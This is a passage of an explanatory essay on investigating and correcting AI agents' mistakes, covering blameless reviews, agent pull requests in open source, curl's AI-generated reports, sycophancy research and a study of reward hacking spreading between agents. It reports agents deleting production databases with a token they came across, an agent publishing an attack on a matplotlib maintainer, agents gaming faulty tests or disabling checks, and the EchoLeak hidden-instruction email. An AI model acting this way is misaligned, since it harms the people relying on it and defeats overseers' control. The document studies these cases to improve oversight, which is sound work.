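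Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency won't use a report against the person who filed it, but it can still act on what it learns from other sources. It may find that a pilot broke the rules, yet waive the penalty if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reported it within ten days and the FAA had found no other violation by that pilot in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover accidents, crimes or cases that reveal a lack of competence.

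A company could copy parts of this. Employees could report an agent's errors privately to one person, who would publish the lessons each month without names. That might bring in reports from people who would never post in a channel with 1,500 members. Removing names wouldn't hide much within a small team, though. If eight people share the sales channel, a report about the third-quarter total points to Dana anyway. The person collecting the reports would also need some independence. The agent's maintainer is an awkward choice because some reports will be about the maintainer's own work.

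As with the hospital units' error counts, a rise in reports wouldn't show that the agent was getting worse. The benefits would also be hard to measure. NASA says nobody can know how many accidents ASRS has prevented, although it can point to safety rules that the reports helped shape.

### Who needs protection when the agent made the mistake?

An agent can't lose its job, so promising not to punish it gives investigators no better evidence. Its confession may not help them much either. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that Claude Opus 5 destroyed a production database after mistaking it for a test database. The title, which translates as "The database is destroyed. I am to blame," quotes the agent's report. The admission is commendably frank, but it doesn't tell anyone what to change. Antipov treats the incident as a lesson in the danger of giving an agent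 unlimited permissions.

People grant an agent its permissions, write its instructions and decide which of its actions need approval. They know things that may not appear in any log, such as that getting a narrower permission would have taken a week, or that they thought the existing one couldn't delete anything. They are more likely to admit this if they trust the company not to use them as a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for an automated system's failure despite having little control over it.

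Agents do offer investigators one advantage, since a team can rerun an agent but can't return an engineer to the same situation with the same assumptions. If the team has kept the request, settings and data, it can give the agent the same task 50 times on an isolated copy and count how often the agent deletes something. Seeing no deletions would be weak reassurance, because an agent that deletes data in 1% of runs has a 61% chance of deleting nothing in 50 independent runs.

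### When "the agent did it" ends the inquiry

Blaming the agent is tempting because it doesn't hurt anyone in the meeting. This may be especially true in a blameless review, where people have agreed not to blame each other. They can write that the agent behaved unpredictably, add a line to its instructions, and end the review without asking why it was able to do so much damage.

In April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent had a problem with its login details during a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing changes. It searched the code, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The token was meant for managing web domains, but it also allowed deletions.

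Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, criticized Railway as well as the agent in a public post and wrote of "systemic failures". Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway changed its own service. Deletions requested by software had taken effect immediately, while those made in the dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions requested by software and also delayed the deletion of backups. It recovered PocketOS's data.

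The two accounts differ on why the token was so powerful. According to the AI Incident Database, all tokens of this kind had full permissions. Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed, but Railway's setup process didn't make the right choice obvious. Railway needs to build narrower permissions if the first account is right, but only a clearer setup page if the second is. Investigators who looked only at the agent would miss this question.

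Railway's repairs would also limit the damage from a faulty script or a tired engineer. But they don't explain why the agent used a token it had come across instead of asking for help, and the agent could still do something similar with another provider. Tom's Hardware noted in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) that it had seen no statement from Anthropic, which made the model, or from Cursor, which made the coding tool.

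Amazon's account of a different incident leaves the agent out almost entirely. In February 2026, Reuters relayed a Financial Times report that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" the previous December, interrupting a cost-management service for 13 hours. Amazon disputed the report and attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". According to The Decoder, it told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

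Investigators can stop as early when they blame "user error" as when they blame the agent. Amazon did look further, since its new safeguards include mandatory peer review for access to production systems, which is sensible whether a person or an agent makes the change. Amazon also has a long-standing internal process for reviewing errors, which may be much more thorough than a statement rebutting a newspaper. Still, if Kiro did choose to delete the environment, a full review should examine why, even if the engineer's permissions were wrong.

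Atlassian says blameless reviews are meant to remove fear so that people state the facts, not to spare their feelings. Some critics think these reviews let everyone avoid responsibility. Atlassian says these critics imagine an awkward family dinner where people smile and hide what they really think. Allspaw adds that engineers are still "on the hook" for helping to make the company safer. They know more about their own error than anyone else does, so they should help design the repair and teach others to avoid it.

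This is a good answer when the person who erred can do that work. An agent can draft a repair, but it can't answer to colleagues next month if the repair never happens. A review of an agent's error therefore needs to name a person responsible for each repair; otherwise the critics will be right. Blamelessness can also have limits. Someone who turned off an approval step after being told to leave it on hasn't made an honest mistake, and the aviation waiver wouldn't cover a deliberate violation either.

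### Finding the causes of an agent's error

Investigators need some idea of what to examine beyond the agent's last action. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident through a chain of causes, and divides the causes of agent incidents into three types.

| Type of cause | What investigators examine |
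| --- | --- |
| System factors | The model's training, the developer's standing instructions, and the software that connects the model to its tools |
| Contextual factors | The wording of the task, the tools the agent could use, and the information it received |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice something, understand it, choose a suitable action or carry it out |

Cognitive errors come last in the chain, and the other factors make them more likely. Ezell and colleagues use the term for observable flaws in an agent's behavior, without assuming that the agent thinks like a human.

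Investigators need three kinds of evidence to test these explanations. Activity logs record the agent's inputs and outputs, including any written reasoning. System documentation shows which version was running and what had recently changed. Information about the tools shows what the agent could do with them and what errors they returned.

Some of this is too sensitive to post widely, such as personal details in the logs or trade secrets in the system documentation. Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports include redacted logs, the exact model version and basic facts about the tools. Developers and the companies that deploy agents would keep the full records for investigators who ask for them.

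The records also have to exist when the review starts. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues noted that Anthropic stored business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some customers had arranged for it to store nothing. A team that relied on such records and waited six weeks to investigate could find them deleted, so saving them should be one of its first steps.

Withholding evidence makes a fix harder to judge, as Ezell and colleagues show with EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's request, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. These failures could call for different repairs, but the public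 advisories leave out the details needed to tell which one happened, so outsiders can't judge whether Microsoft's fix dealt with the cause.

Ezell and colleagues don't test whether their framework leads to better repairs. They also acknowledge that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. A log containing the sentence "this database appears to be unused" is a useful clue, but it doesn't prove that the agent would have spared a database in use.

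Looking for a cause can also make it seem that something must have broken. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) discusses major outages in which no single component failed. The $4.8 million sales figure was a small example, since neither the database nor the query had malfunctioned.

### Three messages about one deleted database

Suppose a developer called Sam asks an agent to "get the staging tests passing again". The tests are failing because some old records don't fit a new format. On Thursday, the agent deletes the staging database and creates an empty one, and the tests pass. Two testers lose the sample orders they have entered since Monday, because the last backup is from Sunday. Lee, who maintains the agent, had given it a key for creating test databases without realizing that the key could also delete them.

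A colleague could post in the engineering channel, "Sam let the agent wipe staging and didn't check what it was doing. Please be more careful, everyone." Or they could spare Sam and write, "The agent went rogue and deleted staging. We've told it never to delete a database again."

A blameless summary would take longer to write:

> At 9:10 this morning, the agent deleted the staging database while trying to get failing tests to pass. Two testers lost the sample orders they had entered since Monday. The request didn't mention that anyone needed the data. We gave the agent a key for creating test databases, but the key could also delete them, and deletions took effect immediately. Lee will replace the key by tomorrow. Noor will set up nightly backups and a 48-hour delay on deletions by next Wednesday. Until then, please don't use the agent on staging. Lee has the full log.

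This message leaves out Sam's name but includes Lee's and Noor's, because they are responsible for repairs. Anyone who saw Sam's message to the agent can still tell who made the request. In the longer postmortem, Sam could explain that "get the tests passing" was supposed to mean editing the tests, and Lee could explain the mix-up about the key. The log should stay with Lee at least until someone has checked it for real customers' details, which developers sometimes copy into staging.

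The three messages lead to different repairs.

| Message | Likely repair | How data could still disappear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blames Sam | Sam watches the agent more closely | Another developer gives the agent a similar task |
| Blames only the agent | A new instruction forbids deleting databases | The agent keeps the database but empties its tables |
| Blameless summary | A narrower key, nightly backups and delayed deletion | The agent finds a more powerful key, and nobody notices the deletion in time |

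The first two repairs are still worth making. Sam could write clearer requests, and an instruction not to delete databases takes a minute to add. But neither changes the key. The blameless repairs have drawbacks too, since someone may now have to delete old test databases by hand. And a polite tone doesn't guarantee a good inquiry, because reviewers could treat everyone kindly and still stop at the unclear request.

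A rough calculation with invented rates shows why the delay is valuable. Suppose the agent does 200 tasks a month on staging and wrongly deletes a database in one task out of 1,000, or about once every five months. An instruction that prevents 90% of these deletions would reduce them to about one every four years, but each could still destroy several days' work. With only the 48-hour delay, the agent would still delete a database every five months, but the team would lose no data as long as somebody noticed within two days. A real team might not know its agent's error rate, but the delay works even if the team has badly misjudged it.

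The log could help the team choose further repairs. If the agent never looked inside the database, requiring it to check for recent activity might help. If it listed the new orders and then deleted them, that requirement would probably achieve little, and the team should focus on what the agent's key allows it to do.

Losing three days of sample orders is a minor accident, but if the production database accepts the same kind of key, it is also a near miss, like the one in 1974 that pilots at other airlines never heard about. The people who run production may not read the channel where developers discuss staging, so Lee should send them the summary directly.

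## What does open-source review show about correcting agents in public?

Open-source projects, which publish their code for anyone to use and improve, correct mistakes where anyone can read the corrections, whereas only Sam's colleagues will read about the deleted staging database. These projects have worked this way for decades, and they now review thousands of changes written by agents. Because their audience is so large, the benefits and drawbacks of visibility are easier to see there than in a company's channel.

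### Why projects review in the open

Anyone can open a pull request on an open-source project. The project's maintainers, who look after its code and not an agent's configuration, discuss the change in a thread, then merge it or close the pull request.

A public review thread leaves a record, so a programmer who wonders five years later why a line of code looks odd can find the argument about it. A student can read the same discussion as an engineer at a large company, without knowing anybody. Newcomers can also learn a project's standards from other people's mistakes before they risk making their own.

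A project may never recover the time it spends teaching newcomers. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) cite research on popular GitHub projects in which casual contributors made up 49% of all contributors but wrote less than 2% of the changes. They also cite a survey of people whose pull requests had failed, in which about 30% said the experience had demotivated them or discouraged them from contributing again. The survey covered rejections of every kind, so it doesn't show how much of this was due to the audience or the tone.

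Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, review changes on public mailing lists, where tone has been a particular problem. Ferreira, Cheng and Adams (2021) studied 1,545 emails about rejected kernel changes. Two thirds of the emails that went beyond technical matters were uncivil, most often because of frustration, name-calling or impatience. People probably lose their tempers more over rejected changes than accepted ones, so the share of uncivil messages in all kernel email may be much lower. They also found civil ways of making the same arguments, which suggests that maintainers could have rejected bad code without insults.

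In September 2018, Linus Torvalds, who created and leads the Linux kernel project, apologized for "flippant attacks in emails" and took several weeks off. The project also replaced its "Code of Conflict", which had told contributors to expect criticism, with a code of conduct that rules out insults and personal attacks. The effect of the new rules is hard to separate from that of Torvalds's promise to behave differently. But the developers tried to change how they criticized each other while still reviewing code on public lists.

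### What happens to agents' pull requests

A good deal of public correction happens in pull requests that are eventually merged. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 567 pull requests that developers had made with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, for 157 projects. The projects merged 83.8% of them, compared with 91.0% of pull requests that the same developers had written without an agent. Of the merged pull requests made with Claude Code, 45.1% needed further changes first, often to fix bugs.

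The rejected pull requests got less attention, and nobody had left an explanation for 59 of the 92 (64.1%). When a maintainer closes one without explanation, everyone can see that it failed, but neither the developer nor an onlooker can tell what to change.

That figure doesn't show that projects treat agents worse than people, because Watanabe and colleagues did not check how often rejected human work went unexplained. Some of the 59 may not have needed an explanation, for example if the developer closed their own pull request.

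Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, studied 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents. Projects merged 71% of them. The researchers sampled 600 of the rejected pull requests and could still open 562. In 228 of these, no person had meaningfully engaged with the work. Another 142 duplicated other pull requests, and 99 failed automatic tests or builds.

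Ehsani and colleagues also report abuse, but give no count of it. They quote one frustrated reviewer who insulted an agent called Devin over its claim to have deleted 200 lines. The comment was rude, but it identified a specific claim that someone could check. The 228 pull requests that nobody reviewed received no such feedback.

### When maintainers call it slop

Maintainers use the term "AI slop" for low-value work that someone has generated with AI and submitted with little care. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop. They found 1,786, all in 76 projects. Most months before September 2025 had five or fewer, but May, June and July 2026 each had more than 300.

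Projects merged only 11 of the pull requests that maintainers had called slop. Half of the unmerged ones were closed within about six and a half hours. Some maintainers had added the word "slop" to the pull request's title, where anyone who later looks through the contributor's history can see it. Raskin and colleagues worry that even their own use of the label could leave the people involved with a lasting stigma, so they try to limit how many individual cases they cite.

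The paper says that maintainers gave no reason in most cases, but its table shows this for only 439 of 1,779, about a quarter. Two projects account for 339 of those, and in the other projects the share was about a tenth. Most maintainers did give a reason, but some reasons were more useful than others. The table lists some of the most common, with a judgment of what a contributor could do about each. Maintainers sometimes gave more than one reason.

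| Maintainer's reason | Pull requests | What the contributor could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 439 | Guess, or ask |
| Breaks the project's AI policy | 141 | Follow the policy, or stop if it bans AI |
| Part of the change makes no sense | 122 | Explain or rework that part |
| Looks AI-generated | 117 | Very little |
| Duplicates another pull request | 76 | Search before starting |
| Not enough evidence of testing | 67 | Test the change and show the results |
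| Doesn't build | 42 | Repair the build |

A maintainer's comment that "this looks like AI" doesn't help the contributor find the bug, even if it is right. Some projects use more helpful automatic messages. One bot asks people to add a screenshot or video if they are human and have tested the change. Another invites them to resubmit if it closed their pull request by mistake. These messages take maintainers no time once someone has set up the bot, although a bot can reject good work.

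### Why maintainers stop explaining

A contributor can generate a change in minutes, but a maintainer may need much longer to explain what is wrong with it. Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the explanation, testing and ownership that a contributor leaves out and the reviewer has to make up for. They surveyed 239 people with code review experience, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Of these, 78% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 26% called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a major problem.

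The extra work has changed how some reviewers write. Among those who gave a substantive answer about communication, 28% described a shift from mentoring to blunter, more businesslike comments. One wrote, "AI reviews are purely transactional. I can be totally blunt." Bluntness is reasonable if only an agent reads the comment, but the person who submitted the change may read it too, and may be a beginner who used AI for a first attempt.

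Few respondents wanted to shut out newcomers they suspected of submitting careless AI-generated work, and 81% chose at least one form of conditional review, such as asking for more evidence first. One reviewer replaced long comments throughout the code with a single checklist, and thought this was fairer to the contributor and less tiring. People who are fed up with AI may have been more likely to answer the survey, so the exact percentages may not hold for reviewers in general.

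An explanation is more likely to be useful in a company than in an open-source project, because the person who gave the agent its task will probably still be there next week, and the agent may be able to save the correction. An open-source maintainer may never hear from a contributor again, so staying silent may be a sensible way for an overloaded volunteer to save time, but it may not suit a sales team.

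### curl's attempts to stop bad reports

Public criticism might also be worthwhile if it discouraged careless submissions. The best-known attempt comes from the project behind curl, a program for transferring data. Its creator, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that curl has up to 30 billion installations, in devices such as phones and cars. Outsiders report possible security flaws to the project, which used to pay between $500 and $10,000 for a genuine one.

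AI made it easy to produce a convincing report without finding anything. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) recounts a talk in which Stenberg described one such report from May 2025. It included fake output from a debugging tool, which mentioned a function that did not exist in curl.

That month, Stenberg began requiring reporters to declare whether they had used AI. In a statement that Willison reproduces, he warned that anyone who said yes could expect follow-up questions to prove their intelligence. This worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting they had used AI. Reporters could avoid the extra questions and suspicion by lying, as long as no one noticed. A company that wants employees to disclose agent use could easily create the same incentive.

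The same statement announced an instant ban for anyone who submitted slop. Two months later, Stenberg (2025) conceded in *Death by a thousand slops* that bans were "toothless" because a banned user could open another account. By then, about 20% of the year's reports were AI slop and only 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. Three or four people each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. Some of them had only about three hours a week for curl.

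Stenberg also tried ridicule. He wrote scathingly about bad reports and kept a public list of links to them, which had 21 entries in July 2025. The list also showed other maintainers what fake reports looked like. He later said in the talk that public shaming had worked to some degree but had not stopped the reports.

Stenberg (2026) then announced, in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, that the project would stop paying for reports on 31 January 2026. Only eight reports arrived during the following month, one of them genuine. But curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne, a platform for security reports, to GitHub, so some people may not have known where to send theirs. Stenberg's weekly email of 27 February 2026 notes that new reports came in as soon as the project returned to HackerOne.

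Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem by April. The project was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate. Nearly all of them were written with some help from AI, and 15–16% described real vulnerabilities.

### Did ridicule help?

The bad reports eventually disappeared, but the ridicule was only one of several possible causes. curl had also introduced the declaration, banned people, ended the payments and changed platforms twice, and AI tools improved over the same period. In *New problem*, an article in the Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen, Stenberg mainly credits the better tools.

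Curl's numbers support that view. In the first half of 2025, about five of every 100 reports it received were genuine. At twice the volume and a 15% success rate, it would have received 200 reports for each of those 100 over a similar period in 2026, about 30 of them genuine. Shaming people might stop them from sending bad reports, but it can't account for the 25 additional genuine ones. At most, it could have led some reporters to check their work more carefully. Maintainers of other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, also told Stenberg that they had seen the same trend, although this came from an informal poll.

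Praise may have helped too. In autumn 2025, Stenberg publicly thanked Joshua Rogers, who had used several AI tools to find possible bugs in curl, and called the results "truly awesome findings". By then, the project had merged 22 fixes based on them. Anyone following the story could see both what a good AI-assisted report looked like and what kind would get its sender mocked.

To measure the effect of ridicule, researchers would need to compare curl with a similar project that took all the same steps except ridicule. They would also need to find the people whom ridicule deterred from reporting. Some would have sent slop, but someone might have noticed a real flaw and not reported it to avoid the risk of appearing on the list. curl's records can't show how many such people there were.

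Better reports have not made the maintainers' lives easier. For a time in October 2026, curl received about ten new reports a day. That month it also limited each contributor to two open pull requests. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 24 October that the limit applies whether or not the contributor uses AI. The limit seems a better response to overload than ridicule because it reduces the work without anyone having to guess who used AI or embarrass them.

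### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

Even a clear and polite correction can go badly if nobody responsible for the agent is there to receive it. In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun opened a pull request to replace a function in matplotlib, a popular Python charting library, with a faster alternative. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request and explained that the task was meant for human contributors.

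The agent then published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and gatekeeping. It had searched his past contributions for evidence that he was a hypocrite, and it speculated that he felt threatened by AI. It also posted a link to the attack in the pull request's thread. Shambaugh later described the episode in his own blog post, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

Shambaugh told the agent in the thread that its post was an inappropriate response to a closed pull request and would normally lead to an immediate ban, but that he would hold off because the situation was so new. Another maintainer explained that the project leaves easy tasks open so newcomers can learn to contribute, and that agents make code easy to write but volunteers still have to review it.

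As news of the attack spread, outsiders joined in and the thread grew much longer than a small code change needed. The maintainers eventually locked it. The agent apologized and promised to read projects' policies before contributing, but people reading the thread could not tell whether its instructions or memory had changed.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, called the project a social experiment, and denied telling the agent to attack Shambaugh. The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality, which included an instruction not to back down when it was right. That instruction may help explain the attack, though nobody has shown that the agent would have behaved differently without it.

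Until then, people in the thread had been arguing with an agent whose instructions only an unknown person could change. A private message to the agent would have had the same problem, so the case is weak evidence against public correction. It is better evidence for requiring every agent to have a named person others can contact. One agent's behavior also can't show how agents usually respond to criticism. Experiments can test that more systematically.

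Publicity let Shambaugh tell his side of the story and may have encouraged the operator to come forward, but it also brought the accusations to many more readers. In a company, the agent's maintainer could have paused the agent and removed the post before most colleagues saw it.

### Security flaws start in private

Projects that review almost everything in public usually make an exception for security flaws, because attackers can exploit a serious flaw described in an open thread before users have a fix. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) explains how curl handled security reports in September 2025. Only the reporter and a seven-person security team could read a new report. The team dismissed most reports and moved ordinary bugs to the public tracker. If a vulnerability was genuine, the team worked out a fix with the reporter before publishing the details.

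Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, wanted reports to stay private only until the team had dealt with them, and then all of them, including the incorrect ones, to become public. Publishing rejected reports lets outsiders check whether the team has dismissed a real problem. It also eventually makes reporters' mistakes public, but the initial privacy avoids putting users at risk.

curl now keeps much less private. Since 26 October 2026, it has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity directly on its public tracker. Only those of high or critical severity stay private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, attributes the change entirely to the flood of reports, which had left the main maintainers overloaded. Over the previous few years, the team had quickly judged more than 90% of reports to be below high severity, so it had been handling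 a great many minor problems in private.

Anyone can now help assess a report. As Stenberg (2026) explains in *Scrutinize our assessments*, maintainers first label it a possible vulnerability, then decide whether it is one and how serious it is. If they decide it is just a bug, an outsider with a convincing argument can get them to reconsider.

Secrecy may also protect users less than it once did. curl's team often receives detailed duplicate reports, and Stenberg warned in April that attackers could find many of the same problems with the same tools. This argument applies to serious flaws too, but delaying attackers even briefly matters more when they could do a lot of damage.

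The first results are encouraging for the maintainers' workload. By mid-November, the project had received more than 50 public reports. Stenberg also copied to the public tracker 45 suspected vulnerabilities that a scanning service run by Anthropic had sent the project. The service had rated 44 low severity and one medium. In his weekly email of 14 November 2026, Stenberg reported that the team had confirmed five of the 45 and considered almost all the rest ordinary bugs. Because these were already on the public tracker, volunteers could start fixing them without waiting for the security team to move them there.

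Stenberg adds in his weekly email of 21 November 2026 that newcomers now have more ways to get involved, and that more than 200 people, a record, had contributed code during the year. The new policy was less than four weeks old, so it can't explain most of that record. It is also too early to know whether attackers have used any of the public reports.

The main risk is that a reporter mistakes a serious flaw for a minor one and posts it publicly. So curl lets anyone who is unsure report the flaw privately and have the team judge its severity. If the flaw is minor, the team asks the reporter to post it on the public tracker and also publishes the private report.

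## How do agents respond to public criticism and to each other's errors?

The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer later apologized, as a person might after losing a public argument. A person can remember such an argument for years, but what an agent retains depends on where the text of the criticism is stored.

### Where criticism goes

When someone replies "that total is wrong", the agent's software adds the reply to the language model's context, the text the model reads before writing its next message. The context may also include other people's replies and older threads. The reply doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set in training, so once the thread drops out of the context, the criticism has no further effect unless the agent saved it.

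If the agent does save the correction in its channel memory, the note appears in its context during later tasks. The note is usually shorter than the thread it came from. For example, "Sales exclude cancelled orders" states the rule but omits the argument about it. That omission helps when the argument was mostly complaints, but it is harmful if someone had listed exceptions, because the agent won't see them in the note.

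A developer can also train a later model on conversations that contain criticism. Training changes the model's weights, so criticism in one thread can affect customers who never saw it. Whether the developer may use a company's messages this way depends on their contract. The effect depends on what the training rewards. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) notes that models can become overly agreeable if training gives too much weight to what users prefer.

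Making criticism public affects an agent's next answer mainly by letting more people add to the agent's context. A public thread could contain objections from a dozen people, rather than from the one person who sends a direct message.

### Giving up a right answer

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with a user's view whether or not the user is right. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven commercial models by replaying short conversations. Each contained a question, the model's answer, a scripted objection from a user, and a request to answer again. They then replayed the conversations without the objection to measure how often the model would have changed its answer anyway.

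Most of the questions asked for a verdict on one of 240 short moral scenarios. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than without the objection. A mild challenge that stated no opinion added only 5 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 responded more to the challenge, which added 22 points, than to the opinion, which added 13. Neither affected Claude Opus 5. Insults had less effect on the models than civil challenges did, so insulting an agent seems a poor way to make it reconsider.

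A changed moral verdict isn't necessarily a mistake. Huang and Zhang also gave the models arithmetic problems, which do have right answers. Under pressure, one model redid the calculation and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. Small open models also differ. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), a challenge with no argument flipped 39% of eligible answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 11% from Mistral-7B.

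In a public channel, an agent may also face a majority that disagrees with it. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) had 23 open models answer questions alone, then again after reading that other models had chosen a different answer. The table shows how often the models switched from a correct answer to the wrong one the others had chosen.

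| What the other models said | General knowledge | Hard science | Obscure facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One gave the wrong answer | 11% | 37% | 43% |
| Most gave the wrong answer, one the right answer | 15% | 46% | 55% |
| All four gave the wrong answer | 23% | 55% | 71% |

Some of the original answers were lucky guesses, which a model has little basis for keeping. When Hussain and Nielbo counted only answers the model had kept against one wrong peer, four wrong peers still changed 15% of them in general knowledge and 34% in hard science. Compared with peers who just stated an answer, those who claimed to be certain were less persuasive, and those who gave a one-line reason were slightly more persuasive.

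Making agents stubborn would be a mistake because it can also lead them to reject valid corrections. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes a model that drops a right answer when a user offers no new information from one that drops a wrong answer after seeing evidence. Hussain and Nielbo found it hard to write instructions that prevent the first behavior and preserve the second. The best method from earlier research raised the share of correct general-knowledge answers that models kept by 7.9 percentage points, but lowered the share of valid corrections they accepted by 15.3 points.

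Asking the models to reason step by step worked better on subjects where they could derive the answer themselves. On those subjects, they kept more right answers and accepted more valid corrections. An office agent can also rerun a database query, which these models could not do. But the query will not show whether "sales" should include cancelled orders, so the agent still has to rely on people for that.

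### Five people, one slide

Suppose the agent posts the correct third-quarter total of $4.2 million in the sales channel. A salesperson replies that the figure is $4.8 million, citing a slide that nobody has updated since the original mistake. Four colleagues who saw the same presentation agree. The agent apologizes and changes its answer to $4.8 million. To anyone who reads the thread later, it will look as if five people caught an error by the agent.

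The five objections are much weaker evidence than they appear, because all five people relied on the same slide. Suppose the agent gets nine out of ten totals right, and someone who checks independently is three times as likely to object to a wrong total as to a right one. One objection raises the chance that the agent is wrong from 10% to 25%, and five independent objections would raise it to 96%. These five count as only one, so the chance is still 25%, which is high enough to justify checking the figure but not changing it.

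Models may not make this distinction. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) asked six small open models a question, showed them six lines asserting the same wrong answer, and asked again. The table shows how often the models gave up a correct answer.

| What the model read before answering again | Correct answers lost |
| --- | --- |
| A request to double-check | 10% |
| Six assertions with no speaker | 67% |
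| Six assertions from "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on | 57% |
| Six assertions from a panel of expert professors | 79% |

Naming six people had no more effect than repeating the sentence six times, so five colleagues who each paste the slide's figure could be as persuasive as five who each checked the database. The models in this experiment had at most 9 billion parameters. Current commercial agents may do better, but Huang and Zhang's results suggest that this varies by model.

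A public channel does let the analyst in finance defend the right answer. Hussain and Nielbo found that one correct dissenter made models less likely to follow a wrong majority, and they attribute this to what the dissenter said rather than to the break in unanimity. The analyst should therefore explain that the slide includes $600,000 of cancelled orders, not just side with the agent. Even so, a wrong majority with one dissenter did more damage than a single wrong peer on all three kinds of question. When the agent's answer is already right, a direct message from one mistaken salesperson may therefore be safer than a public discussion.

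### How cheating spread between agents

Agents that share a workspace read each other's output. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied what happens when some of that output is dishonest. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent.

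Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct program would fail. The instructions told agents not to tamper with the tests or write code for specific test inputs, and to report any task they couldn't complete. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

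In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. The software usually labeled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so it accepted submissions that cheated and rejected honest ones.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of those who saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Part of the problem was a sentence in the team instructions that said code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated.

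Rejecting or penalizing cheats did not reliably deter other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated too. In another, copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record stated that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalized the cheater.

Vaid concludes that rejection offers little protection. That seems slightly too harsh, since 34% is far below 94%, though still well above the 7% who cheated alone. Agents probably copied rejected cheats partly because they could still see a program that passes the test. The "accepted" label may also have made cheating seem permitted, since agents often cited it in their written reasoning.

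Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread from one agent. Each agent could see unlabeled code from six neighbors. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 always submitted honest work. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. On the other, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating doesn't always spread from a planted agent.

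Most of the experiments used a single model, gpt-5.6-luna. Several other models also copied accepted cheats, but Claude Opus 5.5 never did and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This may not be true of other Claude models, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

### What an agent might pick up from a shared channel

Suppose an agent can't finish a nightly report because some data is missing, so it turns off the check for missing data. The report arrives on time and a manager replies, "Great, thanks!" Another agent that searches the channel for help with a similar report would find a working shortcut and what looks like approval of it. Even if the manager later writes "don't do this again", other agents can still find the shortcut and copy it.

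The timing of an objection could matter a great deal. When an honest agent posted a warning in Vaid's team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record hadn't labeled the cheat, but 82% did if the record already showed the cheat as accepted. With one cheater in an unlabeled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two warnings. So it's better for a colleague who spots the disabled check to object before the manager thanks the agent, and a second person who agrees with the objection may also help.

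Agents may be less influenced by an earlier cheat when they start a new conversation with only saved notes instead of the full transcript, at least when nobody has written the cheat down as a rule. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it hadn't.

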